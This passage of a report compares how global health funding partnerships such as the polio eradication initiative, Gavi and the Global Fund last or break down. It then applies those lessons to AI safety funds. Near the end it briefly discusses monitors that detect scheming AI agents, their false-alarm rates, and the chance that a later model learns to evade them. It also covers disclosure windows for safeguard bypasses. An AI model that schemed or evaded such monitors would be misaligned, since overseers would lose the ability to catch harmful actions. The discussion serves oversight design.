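Some of these sums overlap. Rotary raises $50 million a year, and the Gates Foundation adds two dollars for every dollar Rotary raises, so both list the same $100 million. GPEI counts it only once in its total of $21.8 billion. Britain gave $1.8 billion, and India spent $1.3 billion on its own campaigns. GPEI estimates on its *Donors* page that the time of volunteers and health workers in the affected countries is worth about as much as all the international funding.

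The Gates Foundation also turned loans into grants. Between 2011 and 2018, Japan lent Pakistan about $122 million and Nigeria about $70 million for polio work. The foundation repaid Japan when the two countries met agreed performance targets, which gave them a good reason to run their campaigns well.

### Who runs it

GPEI has no legal existence, so a partner agency has to sign each contract. The World Health Assembly formally sets its direction, but the Polio Oversight Board has more practical control. The board is mainly the heads of the partner agencies. Donor governments share one seat, and Saudi Arabia has its own. Any donor that gives at least $100 million a year can now qualify for a seat.

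Under the oversight board, a Strategy Committee chaired by WHO's director of polio eradication meets every two weeks and makes most operational decisions. An Independent Monitoring Board of outside experts publishes assessments of the programme, but the partners can reject its recommendations. Afghanistan and Pakistan, the last two countries with wild polio, have no seat on the oversight board or the Strategy Committee.

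GPEI's partners commissioned a review of these arrangements in 2025. In *Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) Governance Review*, Presern and Phillips (2025) found that interviewees often described the partnership as an inside "club" and worried about group think. Some complained that the committees had dismissed large overspends without properly investigating them.

The reviewers objected most strongly to WHO's double role. They thought its polio director could not always chair the committee impartially while running the programme it discusses. They compared this to Gavi's chief executive chairing Gavi's own policy committee. A single agency had also led the oversight board for nine of the previous 13 years. The reviewers didn't name it, but it is presumably the Gates Foundation, whose Chris Elias chaired the board for years. Most of their findings repeated those of a 2020 review.

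The board replied in GPEI's *POB Response* (November 2025). It refused to give countries seats on the Strategy Committee because choosing representatives would be complicated, but it agreed to invite countries to more of its own meetings. WHO would keep the committee chair, although some board members disagreed, and the board promised to review this after six months. It also agreed to reconsider in late 2026 whether to have an independent chair of its own, who could start in January 2028. The donor governments turned down a second seat and asked for more freedom to send alternates.

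Most Strategy Committee members told the reviewers that any other chair would weaken the programme's influence. That is a fair argument for the fortnightly meetings, where someone has to get vaccinators to an outbreak quickly. It is less convincing for the new quarterly strategy meetings, where the committee may need to question WHO's own work. Refusing to give countries seats is also hard to defend. Including Afghanistan's Taliban government would be awkward, but Gavi and the Global Fund both seat recipient governments.

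The review is limited because Presern and Phillips relied on 38 interviews, mostly with insiders, and spoke only informally to officials from the affected countries.

### The vaccine switch of 2016

Oral polio vaccine contains weakened live viruses. In places with low vaccination rates, these can spread from child to child and slowly regain the ability to paralyse. The vaccine originally covered three types of polio. Wild type 2 had disappeared by 2015, but the type 2 part of the vaccine was causing over 90% of the cases in these vaccine-derived outbreaks, according to GPEI's *OPV Cessation*. In April 2016, countries around the world therefore switched to an oral vaccine without type 2 within a two-week period.

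Children born after the switch no longer got type 2 protection from the oral vaccine, and the injected vaccine meant to protect them was in short supply. Several countries still had the old vaccine in storage more than three months later, which probably started some of the new outbreaks, according to GPEI's *Annex A* (2024). The campaigns to stop those outbreaks were often too late, too small or badly run.

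The outbreaks paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI spent over $1.8 billion fighting them. GPEI's *DRAFT Switch Report* (2024) called the switch "an unqualified failure", according to a news report on the People's Health Movement's website. The draft attributes this mainly to the failure to end the outbreaks, made worse by the "inability or unwillingness of program leadership" to recognise how serious the problem was.

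The switch did prevent some paralysis. The type 2 part of the old vaccine had directly paralysed up to about 200 people a year, so withdrawing it may have prevented as many as 1,600 cases in eight years. The old vaccine would also have kept causing outbreaks. The net harm was therefore smaller than 3,300 cases, but nobody knows exactly how much smaller.

The Strategy Committee commissioned this evaluation and the CDC paid for it, so the partners were willing to fund severe criticism of themselves. But the final version came out in September 2024, more than eight years after the switch, and a committee with an independent chair might have asked for it sooner.

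### Why the last cases cost the most

After missing the 2000 deadline, the partners set several more, including 2005, 2018 and 2026. In October 2024 they moved the deadline again, to the end of 2027 for wild polio and the end of 2029 for type 2 vaccine-derived polio. They also raised the budget from $4.8 billion for 2022–2026 to $6.9 billion for 2022–2029, according to GPEI's *Donors & Financing*.

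Polio cases have fallen enormously. Pakistan alone had an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s, according to Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026). In 2025 the world had 52 cases of wild polio, according to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026). The table shows a typical year's funding divided by the number of cases.

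| | Early years | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Average money per year | $127 million (1985–2002) | $863 million (2022–2029 budget) |
| Cases in one year | 350,000 (1988) | 52 (2025) |
| Money per case | About $360 | About $16.6 million |

This comparison is rough because it ignores inflation and because the current budget also pays for fighting vaccine-derived outbreaks, whose cases are not among the 52. But even counting those cases, the cost per case would still be very high.

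The main reason is that the cost depends on how many children need protection, and that number hardly falls as cases disappear. GPEI vaccinates about 370 million children a year, so $863 million is $2.33 per child. Most infected children have no symptoms, so laboratories also have to keep looking for the virus in places with no cases. Polio would paralyse far more than 52 children a year if vaccination stopped, so preventing one case costs less than $16.6 million.

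The remaining virus also circulates where vaccinators have most trouble reaching children. The Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in September 2024. Afghanistan had six cases in 2023, 21 in 2025 and 50 by early November 2026 (Herriman's *Polio* (2026)). In Pakistan, where vaccinators still go from door to door, cases fell from 31 in 2025 to 11 by the start of December 2026 (Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026)). At least three of the 11 were genetically linked to the virus in Afghanistan. More money would not lift the Taliban's ban, and the partners have only about a year left to meet the 2027 date.

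### WHO's dependence on polio money

In several African countries, polio grants came to pay for a large share of WHO's local staff. These staff also investigated outbreaks of measles and other diseases and helped with routine vaccination. A country that eliminated polio could therefore lose the grants while it still needed the staff.

In 2016 GPEI created a second monitoring board to oversee the transfer of this work to other owners. But to move a laboratory technician to another budget, WHO had to find a ministry or donor willing to take over a salary that polio donors were already paying. Nobody had much reason to volunteer, and everyone could wait longer with each new deadline. Some of Presern and Phillips's interviewees thought the partners had not tried hard enough to understand the incentives in this "polio economy".

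The Gates Foundation handed over Avahan in stages on fixed dates. A similar handover was hard to plan for GPEI because its closing date depended on when polio was eradicated. In early 2025, the United States cancelled or suspended its polio grants to WHO as it prepared to leave the organisation.

Adepoju (2026) reported in *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* that by November 2026 countries were having to choose which parts of the polio system to keep. In one settlement in northern Nigeria, people were still phoning a community organiser about health problems more than a year after his polio project ended.

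### The pledges and cuts of 2025 and 2026

Early in 2025, GPEI was missing $133 million it had expected from the United States that year, according to TRT World's *WHO warns US cuts may delay polio eradication*. It cut its 2026 budget by 30% and planned to focus on the highest-risk areas (Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025)).

In December 2025, donors announced $1.87 billion for GPEI in Abu Dhabi. About a third of this repeated earlier pledges or was money GPEI had already counted, according to its *Investing in Humanity* (2025). The rest cut GPEI's funding shortfall through 2029 from about $1.7 billion to $439 million. The Gates Foundation pledged $1.2 billion, of which $800 million was new, so it supplied nearly two thirds of both the total and the new money. The United States contributed $46 million. Congress had appropriated $265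 million for polio in 2024, though this also covered US agencies' own work.

In March 2026 the British government told Parliament that it planned to stop funding GPEI. Global Health NOW's *UK Cuts Imperil Polio Eradication* (2026) put Britain's usual contribution at £50 million to £100 million a year. GPEI's records show only about $18 million from Britain in each of 2023 and 2024, so the immediate loss may be much smaller. A minister said Britain would still support polio eradication through its core funding for WHO (Parallel Parliament's *Development Aid* (2026)), but WHO can spend that money on other things.

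### A clear goal or sunk costs

A clear goal has probably helped to keep the partners together for 38 years. Anyone can follow the number of cases, and Rotary's members can raise money for the same cause year after year. But because the goal is eradication, the partners have no lesser result at which they can agree to stop. After each missed deadline, supporters can say that the end is near, as one critic of Britain's decision did by comparing it to dropping the baton just before the finish line.

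The partners can't recover the money they have already spent, so it can't justify spending more. Suppose they need four more years at $863 million a year to finish, and could instead keep polio under control for an invented figure of $400 million a year. Trying to finish would cost an extra $1.85 billion over four years. If they succeeded, they would then save $400 million a year, or $8 billion over the next 20 years. The attempt would be worth the money if it had at least a 23% chance of success, or a lower chance if we also counted the children it would save from paralysis.

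This calculation excludes the $21.8 billion spent up to 2024. The missed deadlines still matter because they are evidence about the chance of success.

The United States and Britain, the two largest government donors, made deep cuts despite their past spending, which suggests that sunk costs weren't what held the coalition together. They were cutting aid in general, so the cuts don't necessarily reflect a judgment about polio. The Gates Foundation and Rotary stayed, which could be because eradication is one of their main aims or because they have already spent billions on it. WHO and UNICEF have a more practical reason to continue, since polio grants pay many of their staff.

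## What made these partnerships last or break down

The polio partners have stayed together for 38 years without a legal body of their own. IAVI has its own board and reserves, yet it lost more than a third of its funding in one year. The table compares the cases on features that might explain such differences. The funders' shares cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Partnership | A leading funder's share | Who sets the agenda | Who picks grantees | How a funder can leave or punish | Planned end |
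|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | NIH and Wellcome, 90% of human sequencing between them | The main funders | Each funder | Drop laboratories that withhold data | 2005 (finished in 2003) |
| Grand Challenges, 2005 grants | Gates, 93% | A board of 20 | Expert panels, then a small committee and funders' staff | Refuse a grant | When the grants ran out |
| UK Biobank | British government, 54% of the first £61 million | Its board, and whoever pays for new measurements | No grants; UK Biobank approves users | Stop paying after 2029 | None |
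| India Alliance | Indian government, 67% | Both funders | Foreign reviewers, then interviewers | Cut its share, which may trigger a matching cut | New awards until 2030/31 |
| Avahan | Gates, the main funder | Gates | Gates and a non-profit in each state | Hand over on agreed dates | Handover by 2013 |
| MMV | Gates, about $37 million a year | Its board, for malaria only | MMV, with scientific advice | Decline to renew | None |
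| DNDi | Britain, 19% in 2025 | Its board, within donors' earmarks | DNDi, with scientific advice | Cut a grant | None |
| IAVI | US government, 47% in 2024 | Its board, within donors' earmarks | IAVI | End a grant at once | None |
| CEPI | Japan, 27% of launch pledges | A board with eight independents out of twelve | Managers, a committee or the board, depending on size | Stop paying and lose its vote | None |
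| Gavi | United States, 13% since 2000 | A board of 28 | Income decides which countries qualify | Withhold money and risk its seat | None |
| Pneumococcal AMC | Italy, 42% | Six donors, after expert advice | UNICEF, among vaccines that meet the standard | Default, which the World Bank would cover | Ten-year contracts |
| Global Fund | United States, 35% | A board, with two thirds of both voting groups | An independent panel, then the board | Pay late or pledge less | None |
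| GPEI | Gates, 28% up to 2024 | Mainly the heads of the partner agencies | The partner agencies | Stop giving | When polio is gone |

### Partnerships that closed

Every programme in the table either survived or ended on purpose, so any feature they share could look like a cause of success. Comparing them with partnerships that closed is a useful check.

The Health Metrics Network began in 2005 to help poorer countries record basic facts such as births, deaths and causes of death. Its members included countries, aid agencies, foundations and technical experts, according to UN News' *New UN-backed global partnership aims to boost access to health information* (2005). It dissolved on 31 May 2013. WHO's *Hosted health partnerships* (2013) reports the closure without giving a cause, so the case shows only that a broad membership wasn't enough to keep the network going.

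Roll Back Malaria coordinated and promoted malaria control for 17 years from an office at WHO. In 2015 its board recommended disbanding that office because of a planned restructuring and "continued financial difficulties", according to ACT Consortium's *The Roll Back Malaria board announces closure of RBM secretariat* (2015), but the partnership planned to continue in a new form. Poor performance doesn't seem to have been the reason, since an external evaluation two years earlier had found that the partnership contributed significantly to malaria control, and the world had just met its target of reversing the spread of the disease.

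The Global Health Workforce Alliance, which campaigned for more health workers, was also short of money by 2013. Its donors had expected it to last ten years, until 2016, and they agreed to keep it going until then. WHO advanced some money in the meantime.

A partnership can close without having failed. The Decade of Vaccines Collaboration, which produced a global vaccination plan, closed its secretariat at the end of 2012 because its founders had never wanted another permanent organisation (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Decade of Vaccines Collaboration Secretariat Closes* (2013)).

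These four bodies mostly coordinated or promoted other people's work, whereas UK Biobank owns half a million people's samples and Gavi buys vaccines that countries rely on. An office is probably easier to close when nobody depends on it for medicine. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the US government ended IAVI's grant even though participants in one study depended on it for drugs.

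### Five possible explanations

A measurable goal helps partners work together, but it doesn't keep them paying. The genome project's funders could count the bases each laboratory released, and the polio partners can count cases. Yet the United States and Britain cut their polio funding when very few wild cases remained, and Roll Back Malaria's office closed just after the world met its malaria target. UK Biobank and the India Alliance have both lasted without a fixed end point.

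A separate legal body mainly gives a partnership control over its staff and contracts. The Stop TB Partnership, which WHO also hosted, wanted that control in 2013. A study commissioned by its board had found that WHO had been a valuable host, but that WHO's rules limited the partnership's freedom and another host would cost less. The board asked for authority over strategy, money and the hiring and firing of its chief. WHO's director-general insisted on WHO's rules and offered to help the partnership move. However, the genome and polio partners managed without a separate legal body, and having one didn't protect IAVI from its largest donor.

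Having many donors gives some protection. DNDi's income fell by 15% in 2025, while IAVI's grants and contributions fell by 38%. But having many donors protects less when they have the same reasons to leave, and in 2025 the largest governments all cut aid at the same time. Donors that look separate can also be part of the same government. A health researcher who advises the Gates Foundation told Undark (2025) that South Africa's top research funders had been three US agencies, the NIH, USAID and the CDC, and that nobody could replace them.

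Grant selection is fairer when funders stay out of it, but there is little sign that this makes a partnership last longer. The Global Fund's independent panel didn't prevent the funding crises of 2011 and 2025, and the genome project succeeded even though each funder chose its own laboratories. The separation is also hard to achieve. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* describes the Gates Foundation's rules for an employee who sits on a grantee's board. The employee must disclose the position and stay out of decisions on the grant or, if that isn't possible, get a manager's approval. These rules address one person's conflict of interest, but the foundation still decides on the grant.

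Of the five, an agreed exit rule has the best record, at least for ending a programme in an orderly way. Because Avahan's dates were agreed, the foundation and the Indian government had time to learn from the first bad round of transfers. The Workforce Alliance's ten-year limit probably also made it easier to rescue, since donors knew they were paying for only three more years.

Exit rules are much weaker against a donor that no longer wants to cooperate. The United States gave WHO the required year's notice but stopped paying during that year and left with a debt outstanding. In the pneumococcal advance market commitment (AMC), the World Bank had promised to pay if a donor defaulted, so the vaccine companies didn't have to rely on all six donors to pay.

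### When more money meant more control

Funders gained the most control when their partners needed them more than the reverse. The NIH and Wellcome could have sequenced the genome without Germany, so German laboratories had to accept the data rules. The United States had supplied only 13% of Gavi's money, but Gavi couldn't easily replace $600 million during a shortage, so Gavi made a promise about thimerosal.

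Unequal contributions mattered less when the partners had agreed on the rules in advance. Four drug companies paid for half of UK Biobank's main genome sequencing and got nine months of exclusive access to the data, but no seats on the board. The United States provides about a third of the Global Fund's money but has one of 20 votes, though it can still pay late.

### The Gates Foundation's influence on WHO

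The Gates Foundation made 640 grants to WHO from 2000 to 2024, worth a total of $5.5 billion. Researchers sorted them by purpose and found that almost 60% of the money went to polio, 0.7% to strengthening health systems and 0.2% to water and sanitation, BMJ Group reported. Less than 1% went to noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide.

A donor that provides a small share of an organisation's budget can still dominate one of its programmes. The Gates Foundation provided 9.5% of WHO's total revenue between 2010 and 2023. But it provided 56.5% of WHO's funding for polio eradication in 2022 and 2023, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*.

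A recipient can offset an earmark by moving its other money, but WHO has little unrestricted money to move. *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023) used WHO's accounts to trace its funding from 2010 to 2021. Member states' compulsory dues, which WHO can spend as it likes, fell from 25% of its programme budget to 12%. Voluntary contributions supplied the rest, and donors tied 89% of those to particular projects.

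On those figures, donors had tied about $78 of every $100 to specific uses, leaving $22 with some flexibility. Suppose WHO wanted to spend $30 on health systems, and donors had earmarked only $3 for them. Even if WHO put all $22 of its flexible money into health systems, it would reach only $25.

The main defence of the foundation is that governments created this gap. Dues supplied three quarters of WHO's revenue in the 1970s. In the early 1980s the member states stopped raising them except for inflation, and in 1993 they stopped adjusting for inflation too. By 1994, six years before the Gates Foundation existed, critics were complaining that WHO's priorities followed donors' preferences, according to *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era*. Philanthropies' share of voluntary contributions fell from 24% in 2016 to 17% in 2020, Iwunna and colleagues found, so governments did most of the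 earmarking.

The defence has some force even for diseases the foundation is accused of neglecting. In 2019, the foundation supplied about 10% of funding for noncommunicable diseases, more than any other donor in *An analysis of policy and funding priorities of global actors*, although this was less than 2% of its own health funding.

This explains why WHO needed outside money, but it doesn't justify the foundation's conditions. The foundation could have given more of its $5.5 billion without restrictions. Still, WHO's member states had voted to eradicate polio 12 years before the foundation existed, so the polio grants are weak evidence that Gates imposed a new priority. His money more likely kept polio near the top of WHO's list when other donors might have let it slip.

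Grant totals may also understate a foundation's influence. Participants in *Private capital in a public field*, an interview study of German health policy, described foundations spreading grants among advocacy groups, research institutes, think tanks and UN agencies. Several thought these grants had built networks that promoted the foundations' priorities. These are the interviewees' impressions, but a minister who hears the same advice from several organisations may not realise that they share a funder.

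### Whether aid displaces governments' own spending

Outside money can also create a funding gap, because a health ministry may move some of its own money to roads or schools if a donor pays for clinics.

*Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) compared health aid with governments' own health spending from 1995 to 2006. For every dollar of health aid they received, governments moved between 43 cents and $1.14 of their own money out of health. Where non-governmental organisations received most of the aid, governments' own health spending seemed to rise.

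The economist David Roodman challenged this in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012). He accepted that aid and low government spending might go together, but argued that the study hadn't shown which caused which. Donors may give more to countries that spend little on health. The study used a statistical method meant to rule this out, but the method failed its own validity test when Roodman reran it in a simpler form.

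Two Stanford researchers also challenged the original study, claiming that a few unusual data points had driven its result. They later acknowledged in *Retraction* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2012) that they had reported the wrong statistical model and that the correct one gave results similar to the original study's. In *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013), members of the original team gave a central estimate of 46 cents, with a range of 24 to 67 cents.

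A funder that plans to leave most needs to know whether the government will restore the spending it cut when aid arrived. Dieleman and Hanlon (2013) studied 119 countries over 16 years in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure*. They found that governments cut their own health spending by about 62 cents when aid rose by a dollar, but they found no significant increase when aid fell by a dollar.

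Suppose a government spends $200 million on health and a donor adds $100 million. If the government cuts its own spending by 62 cents for each donor dollar, it spends $138 million, and the total rises to only $238 million. If the donor then leaves and the government replaces none of the lost aid, health spending falls to $138 million, $62 million less than before the donor arrived. The drop may be smaller in practice, because the estimate of how governments respond to falling aid was too uncertain to rule out full replacement.

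Newer evidence points to a smaller effect. In *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, Federspiel and Borghi (2026) studied 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. When health aid through governments rose by 1% as a share of GDP, governments' own health spending fell by 0.026% the next year. At average levels of aid and spending, that is a loss of roughly 16 cents per dollar of aid. The loss could grow over time, because each year's health budget depends heavily on the last. But the effect disappeared when they measured spending per person, and aid that bypassed governments had no such effect.

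Displacement probably happens, but nobody has a reliable figure for it. It isn't necessarily wasteful. *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2013) points out that a government might spend the money it saves on clean water or on new cars for the cabinet. It also notes that American states and towns displace 10 to 75 cents of each dollar they get from higher levels of government.

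Paying non-governmental groups directly, as Avahan did, seems to avoid displacing government spending, but the government has to take on a whole programme when the funder leaves.

### Disputes over values and disputes over money

Arguments about patents, access and vaccine safety have seldom stopped a programme, though they have attracted a lot of attention. Germany and the genome project's main funders disagreed about patents for years, but the German laboratories kept sequencing. CEPI weakened its access policy despite MSF's objections and kept its main donors.

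Funding cuts have done far more visible damage to these partnerships than disagreements have. The 2025 cuts ended IAVI's African HIV programme, took about $1.4 billion from grants the Global Fund had already awarded, and forced the Global Polio Eradication Initiative to cut its 2026 budget by 30%, even though its partners still agreed on the goal.

A dispute over values is much more dangerous to a partnership when the objector also controls a budget. MSF had a reasonable case against CEPI's policy but no contribution to withdraw. The US government, which was withholding money from Gavi, got a concession even though Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s case against Gavi's vaccines was poor.

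Disputes over values can do harm even when a partnership loses no money. If a vaccine contract has weak access terms, the partnership may keep all its donors while poor patients wait. Several articles reviewed in *The role of global health partnerships in vaccine equity* also argue that the Gates Foundation has weakened bodies such as WHO, where poorer countries have a voice. Gavi and the Global Fund give those countries board seats, but at Gavi they have only five of the 27 votes, whereas every member state has a vote at WHO.

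## Which lessons carry over to AI safety funding

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment (getting a system to do what people intend) and control (limiting the damage when it doesn't). Since 2023, governments, charities and AI companies have set up several joint funds for this work. They are small by global health standards. The main one has about a fifth as much money as the Gates Foundation's latest large grant to Medicines for Malaria Venture.

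### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a fund that the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first backers included British and Canadian public bodies, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business (AWS) and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

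By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million and AISI had announced 60 grants, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Microsoft, OpenAI and an Australian government institute had joined by then. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

It is unclear whether the £27 million includes free computing. At the launch, AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, described these as an addition to the £15 million. AISI did not explain in its later announcements how it counted them. The table shows the difference this makes, assuming that AWS provides the full £5 million and everything else is cash.

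| | Credits come on top | Credits are included |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for grants | £27 million | £22 million |
| Average cash per project | £450,000 | £367,000 |
| OpenAI's share of the cash | 20.7% | 25.5% |

AISI's own staff have the most influence over who gets a grant. They rejected most applicants at the first stage, cutting more than 800 applications to 101, and 60 of those succeeded. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a "research sponsor" from AISI to improve the proposal. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

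Each of the Alignment Project's funders keeps some control. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each can review and score applications by its own criteria, and one or more funders sign the agreement with each grantee's institution. The project therefore seems to fall between a pooled fund and parallel funding. Canada also earmarked its contribution of up to $1 million for Canadian research. The money went to four projects, which get $165,000 each for the first year, according to Brooks (2026), *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

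Seven outside experts advise on the research focus, and some have ties to the backers or grantees. One adviser, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest when it assesses applications, and its guidance gives the advisers no role in choosing which to fund. Overlaps like these are hard to avoid in a small field. The India Alliance dealt with the same problem by using foreign reviewers, but leading alignment researchers tend to know each other across borders. AISI could draw more reviewers from economics, statistics and cryptography, where it is already trying to recruit grantees.

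In February 2026 UK AISI promised to open a second round that summer. By August, its *The Alignment Project* was telling researchers that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, although AISI expected to run other academic grant schemes. It gave no reason for the change.

### The American funds

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds most fields of basic science, started an earlier joint programme in 2023. Its partners were Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and the closely linked foundation Good Ventures. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set a planned budget of $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for the NSF to pass on to researchers. The NSF later announced awards of $10.9 million. The last deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the call.

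The NSF barred employees of both philanthropies from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. Other joint funds could easily copy this rule.

The AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with over $10 million, relies more on companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into it, along with Schmidt Sciences, two other foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, at first ran the fund "independently", according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

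In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the companies' forum took over the fund. That December the fund announced 11 grants worth over $5 million, chosen from more than 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). It has now made two rounds of grants and plans to spend the rest of its money on narrow projects that address urgent problems (Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page). The fund lost its independent manager by accident, and the forum's account doesn't suggest that the donors had agreed on a replacement in advance.

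A newer American programme, AI Forge, lets companies influence its research agenda early. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs it with the National Science Foundation and a standards centre in the Commerce Department. DARPA (2026) drew its list of research challenges partly from a workshop with eight leading AI companies. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

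### Release rules and early access

AISI and its partners have argued for the Alignment Project mainly on the grounds that the problem is urgent. At the launch, Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences compared the effort the problem needs to the energy behind "past scientific revolutions". That analogy is too loose to guide a funder, and the biomedical programmes offer more specific methods.

A release rule like the one in Wellcome's and the NIH's genome grants is the simplest practice to copy. AISI decides on publication case by case and advises grantees to check with their funder before sharing results. Grantees own their inventions, but the Alignment Project gets a free licence to use them. The licence helps the funders but doesn't oblige anyone to publish.

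A funder could require grantees to publish code, test results and failed experiments by a fixed date unless they can identify a specific danger in publishing them. AISI normally pays grantees monthly, after they report on their milestones, so it could enforce such a rule by withholding the next payment.

Researchers might refuse AISI's conditions. AISI pays for a much smaller share of AI safety research than Wellcome and the NIH did of human sequencing, and a researcher who dislikes the conditions may be able to get a job at an AI company. But academics have fewer options. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, a third of the Alignment Project's £27 million, so a university group that wants outside money would think hard before turning AISI down.

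AI Forge already has a weaker version of this rule. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* reports that participants should expect to share intellectual property with one another, preferably under open-source licences. Sharing only with members would leave out other researchers and the public.

However, daily release would be a mistake. Maynard Olson objected that laboratories need time to check their data, and this objection is stronger in AI safety because a company might rely on a mistaken claim that a model is safe.

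UK Biobank gave drug companies exclusive access for a limited time, and the same arrangement could serve a different purpose in AI safety. When a researcher finds a way around a model's safeguards, the AI company needs to see the research first so it can fix the flaw before criminals read about it.

Suppose a grantee finds such a flaw on 1 March. The grant agreement could give the affected companies 90 days to fix it and let the grantee publish on 30 May whether or not they have. The fixed date gives the companies a reason to hurry. UK Biobank's nine months would be too long, since a company might have replaced the model by then and could dismiss the finding as out of date.

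### Limits on companies' money and votes

DNDi limits each donor to 25% of its funding. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project would fall within that limit if the project's £27 million excludes cloud credits. If the £27 million includes the credits and the fund counts only cash, OpenAI would slightly exceed the limit. A fund that wants a limit therefore has to decide first how to value free computing.

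A limit on each donor would also miss the bigger risk, which is that AI companies together supply most of a fund. Three of them could each give 20%, for a total of 60%, without any of them reaching the limit. Although they compete, they may all dislike the same research, such as a study that strengthens the case for regulation. A joint limit on all AI companies would work better. If it were 40%, for example, they could give at most £2 for every £3 from other donors.

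But a joint limit could force a fund to refuse money the field needs. It would also reduce how much the companies could give whenever a government cut its contribution, as DNDi's rule does. A fund could soften this by letting companies exceed the limit if the extra money went into a reserve for later years.

A board with an independent majority, like CEPI's, would protect a fund without requiring it to refuse any money. Under AISI's guidance, a selection board makes the final decision, but the guidance does not name the board's members or guarantee that most will be outsiders. The AI Safety Fund needs an independent majority more than AISI does, because the companies' own forum now runs the fund. If its donors had set up such a board in 2023, only the fund's office staff would have changed when Meridian closed.

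But CEPI's independent members choose most of their own successors. In AI safety, where many experts have worked for an AI company or taken money from one, such a board could slowly fill with people who think alike. The NSF's ban on funders' employees could help if a fund applied it to board seats and extended it to recent employees.

### Planned handovers and purchase commitments

AI safety funds have planned less carefully for the end of their grants than the Gates Foundation did for Avahan. AISI recommended that Alignment Project grants last six months to two years. A six-month project that began when AISI announced the awards in February 2026 would have ended in August, around the time researchers learned that a similar round was unlikely that year.

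A university can't easily keep a young researcher for a year on the chance that a new scheme will appear. AISI could have named a likely next funder for each kind of project at the start. Two of its backers, UK Research and Innovation and the Canadian programme behind the four earmarked grants, also fund research themselves. They could agree to consider successful projects six months before the money runs out. AISI could also set aside enough to cover a delay, because the first round of the Avahan handover showed that a successor's money often arrives late.

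Advance market commitments are harder to copy. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposed them for research by AI systems, and they could in principle also be used for safety tools. Apollo Research, one of the AI Safety Fund's grantees, is building monitors that detect when an AI agent is scheming, or secretly working against its instructions. Donors could promise to subsidise the first such monitor that meets a published standard.

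Writing that standard would take some care. Suppose AI agents take a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and each monitor in the table catches nine of those 10.

| Share of harmless actions that trigger an alarm | Harmful actions caught per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | About 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 9 | About 10 |

Suppose AI systems take about a million actions a day, and ten are harmful. With a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones, staff would have to check about 10,000 harmless actions a day to find nine harmful ones, so they would probably start ignoring the alarms. Experts could write a stricter standard, but a later model might learn to evade any monitor that met it.

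Kremer's safeguard against useless vaccines was to charge the buyer a small amount. This would work less well in AI safety because the likely buyers are AI companies. A health ministry wants a vaccine that prevents disease, but an AI company might refuse a monitor because it works well and slows down a profitable product. A government could buy the monitor for its own use or require companies to use one, but a legal requirement might create enough demand without a subsidy.

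Donald Light's objection that only large companies can afford to wait years for payment also applies to AI safety. AI developers have the most money and computing power in the field, so a prize for distant results could pay them for work they should be doing anyway. Ordinary grants are better for most alignment research at this stage.

### Research without a finish line

Genome researchers could count the bases they sequenced, and vaccine buyers can count doses, but nobody knows what it would mean to finish making AI safe. The NSF tried to define success for its programme by saying that developers should be able to explain informally why a system is safe to use in unpredictable environments, and then support the explanation with rigorous evidence that the system meets precise safety specifications. This is a sensible aim, but it doesn't give funders a number to track from year to year.

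Funders can still set endpoints for particular methods, even though the field as a whole has none. One of Canada's four projects, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, aims to estimate failure rates that are too low for ordinary testing to detect. If a model fails on average once in a million uses, a tester who tries it three million times still has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A funder could ask for a method that estimates such a rate to within a factor of ten from 10,000 tests, and check it on a system whose true failure rate is known.

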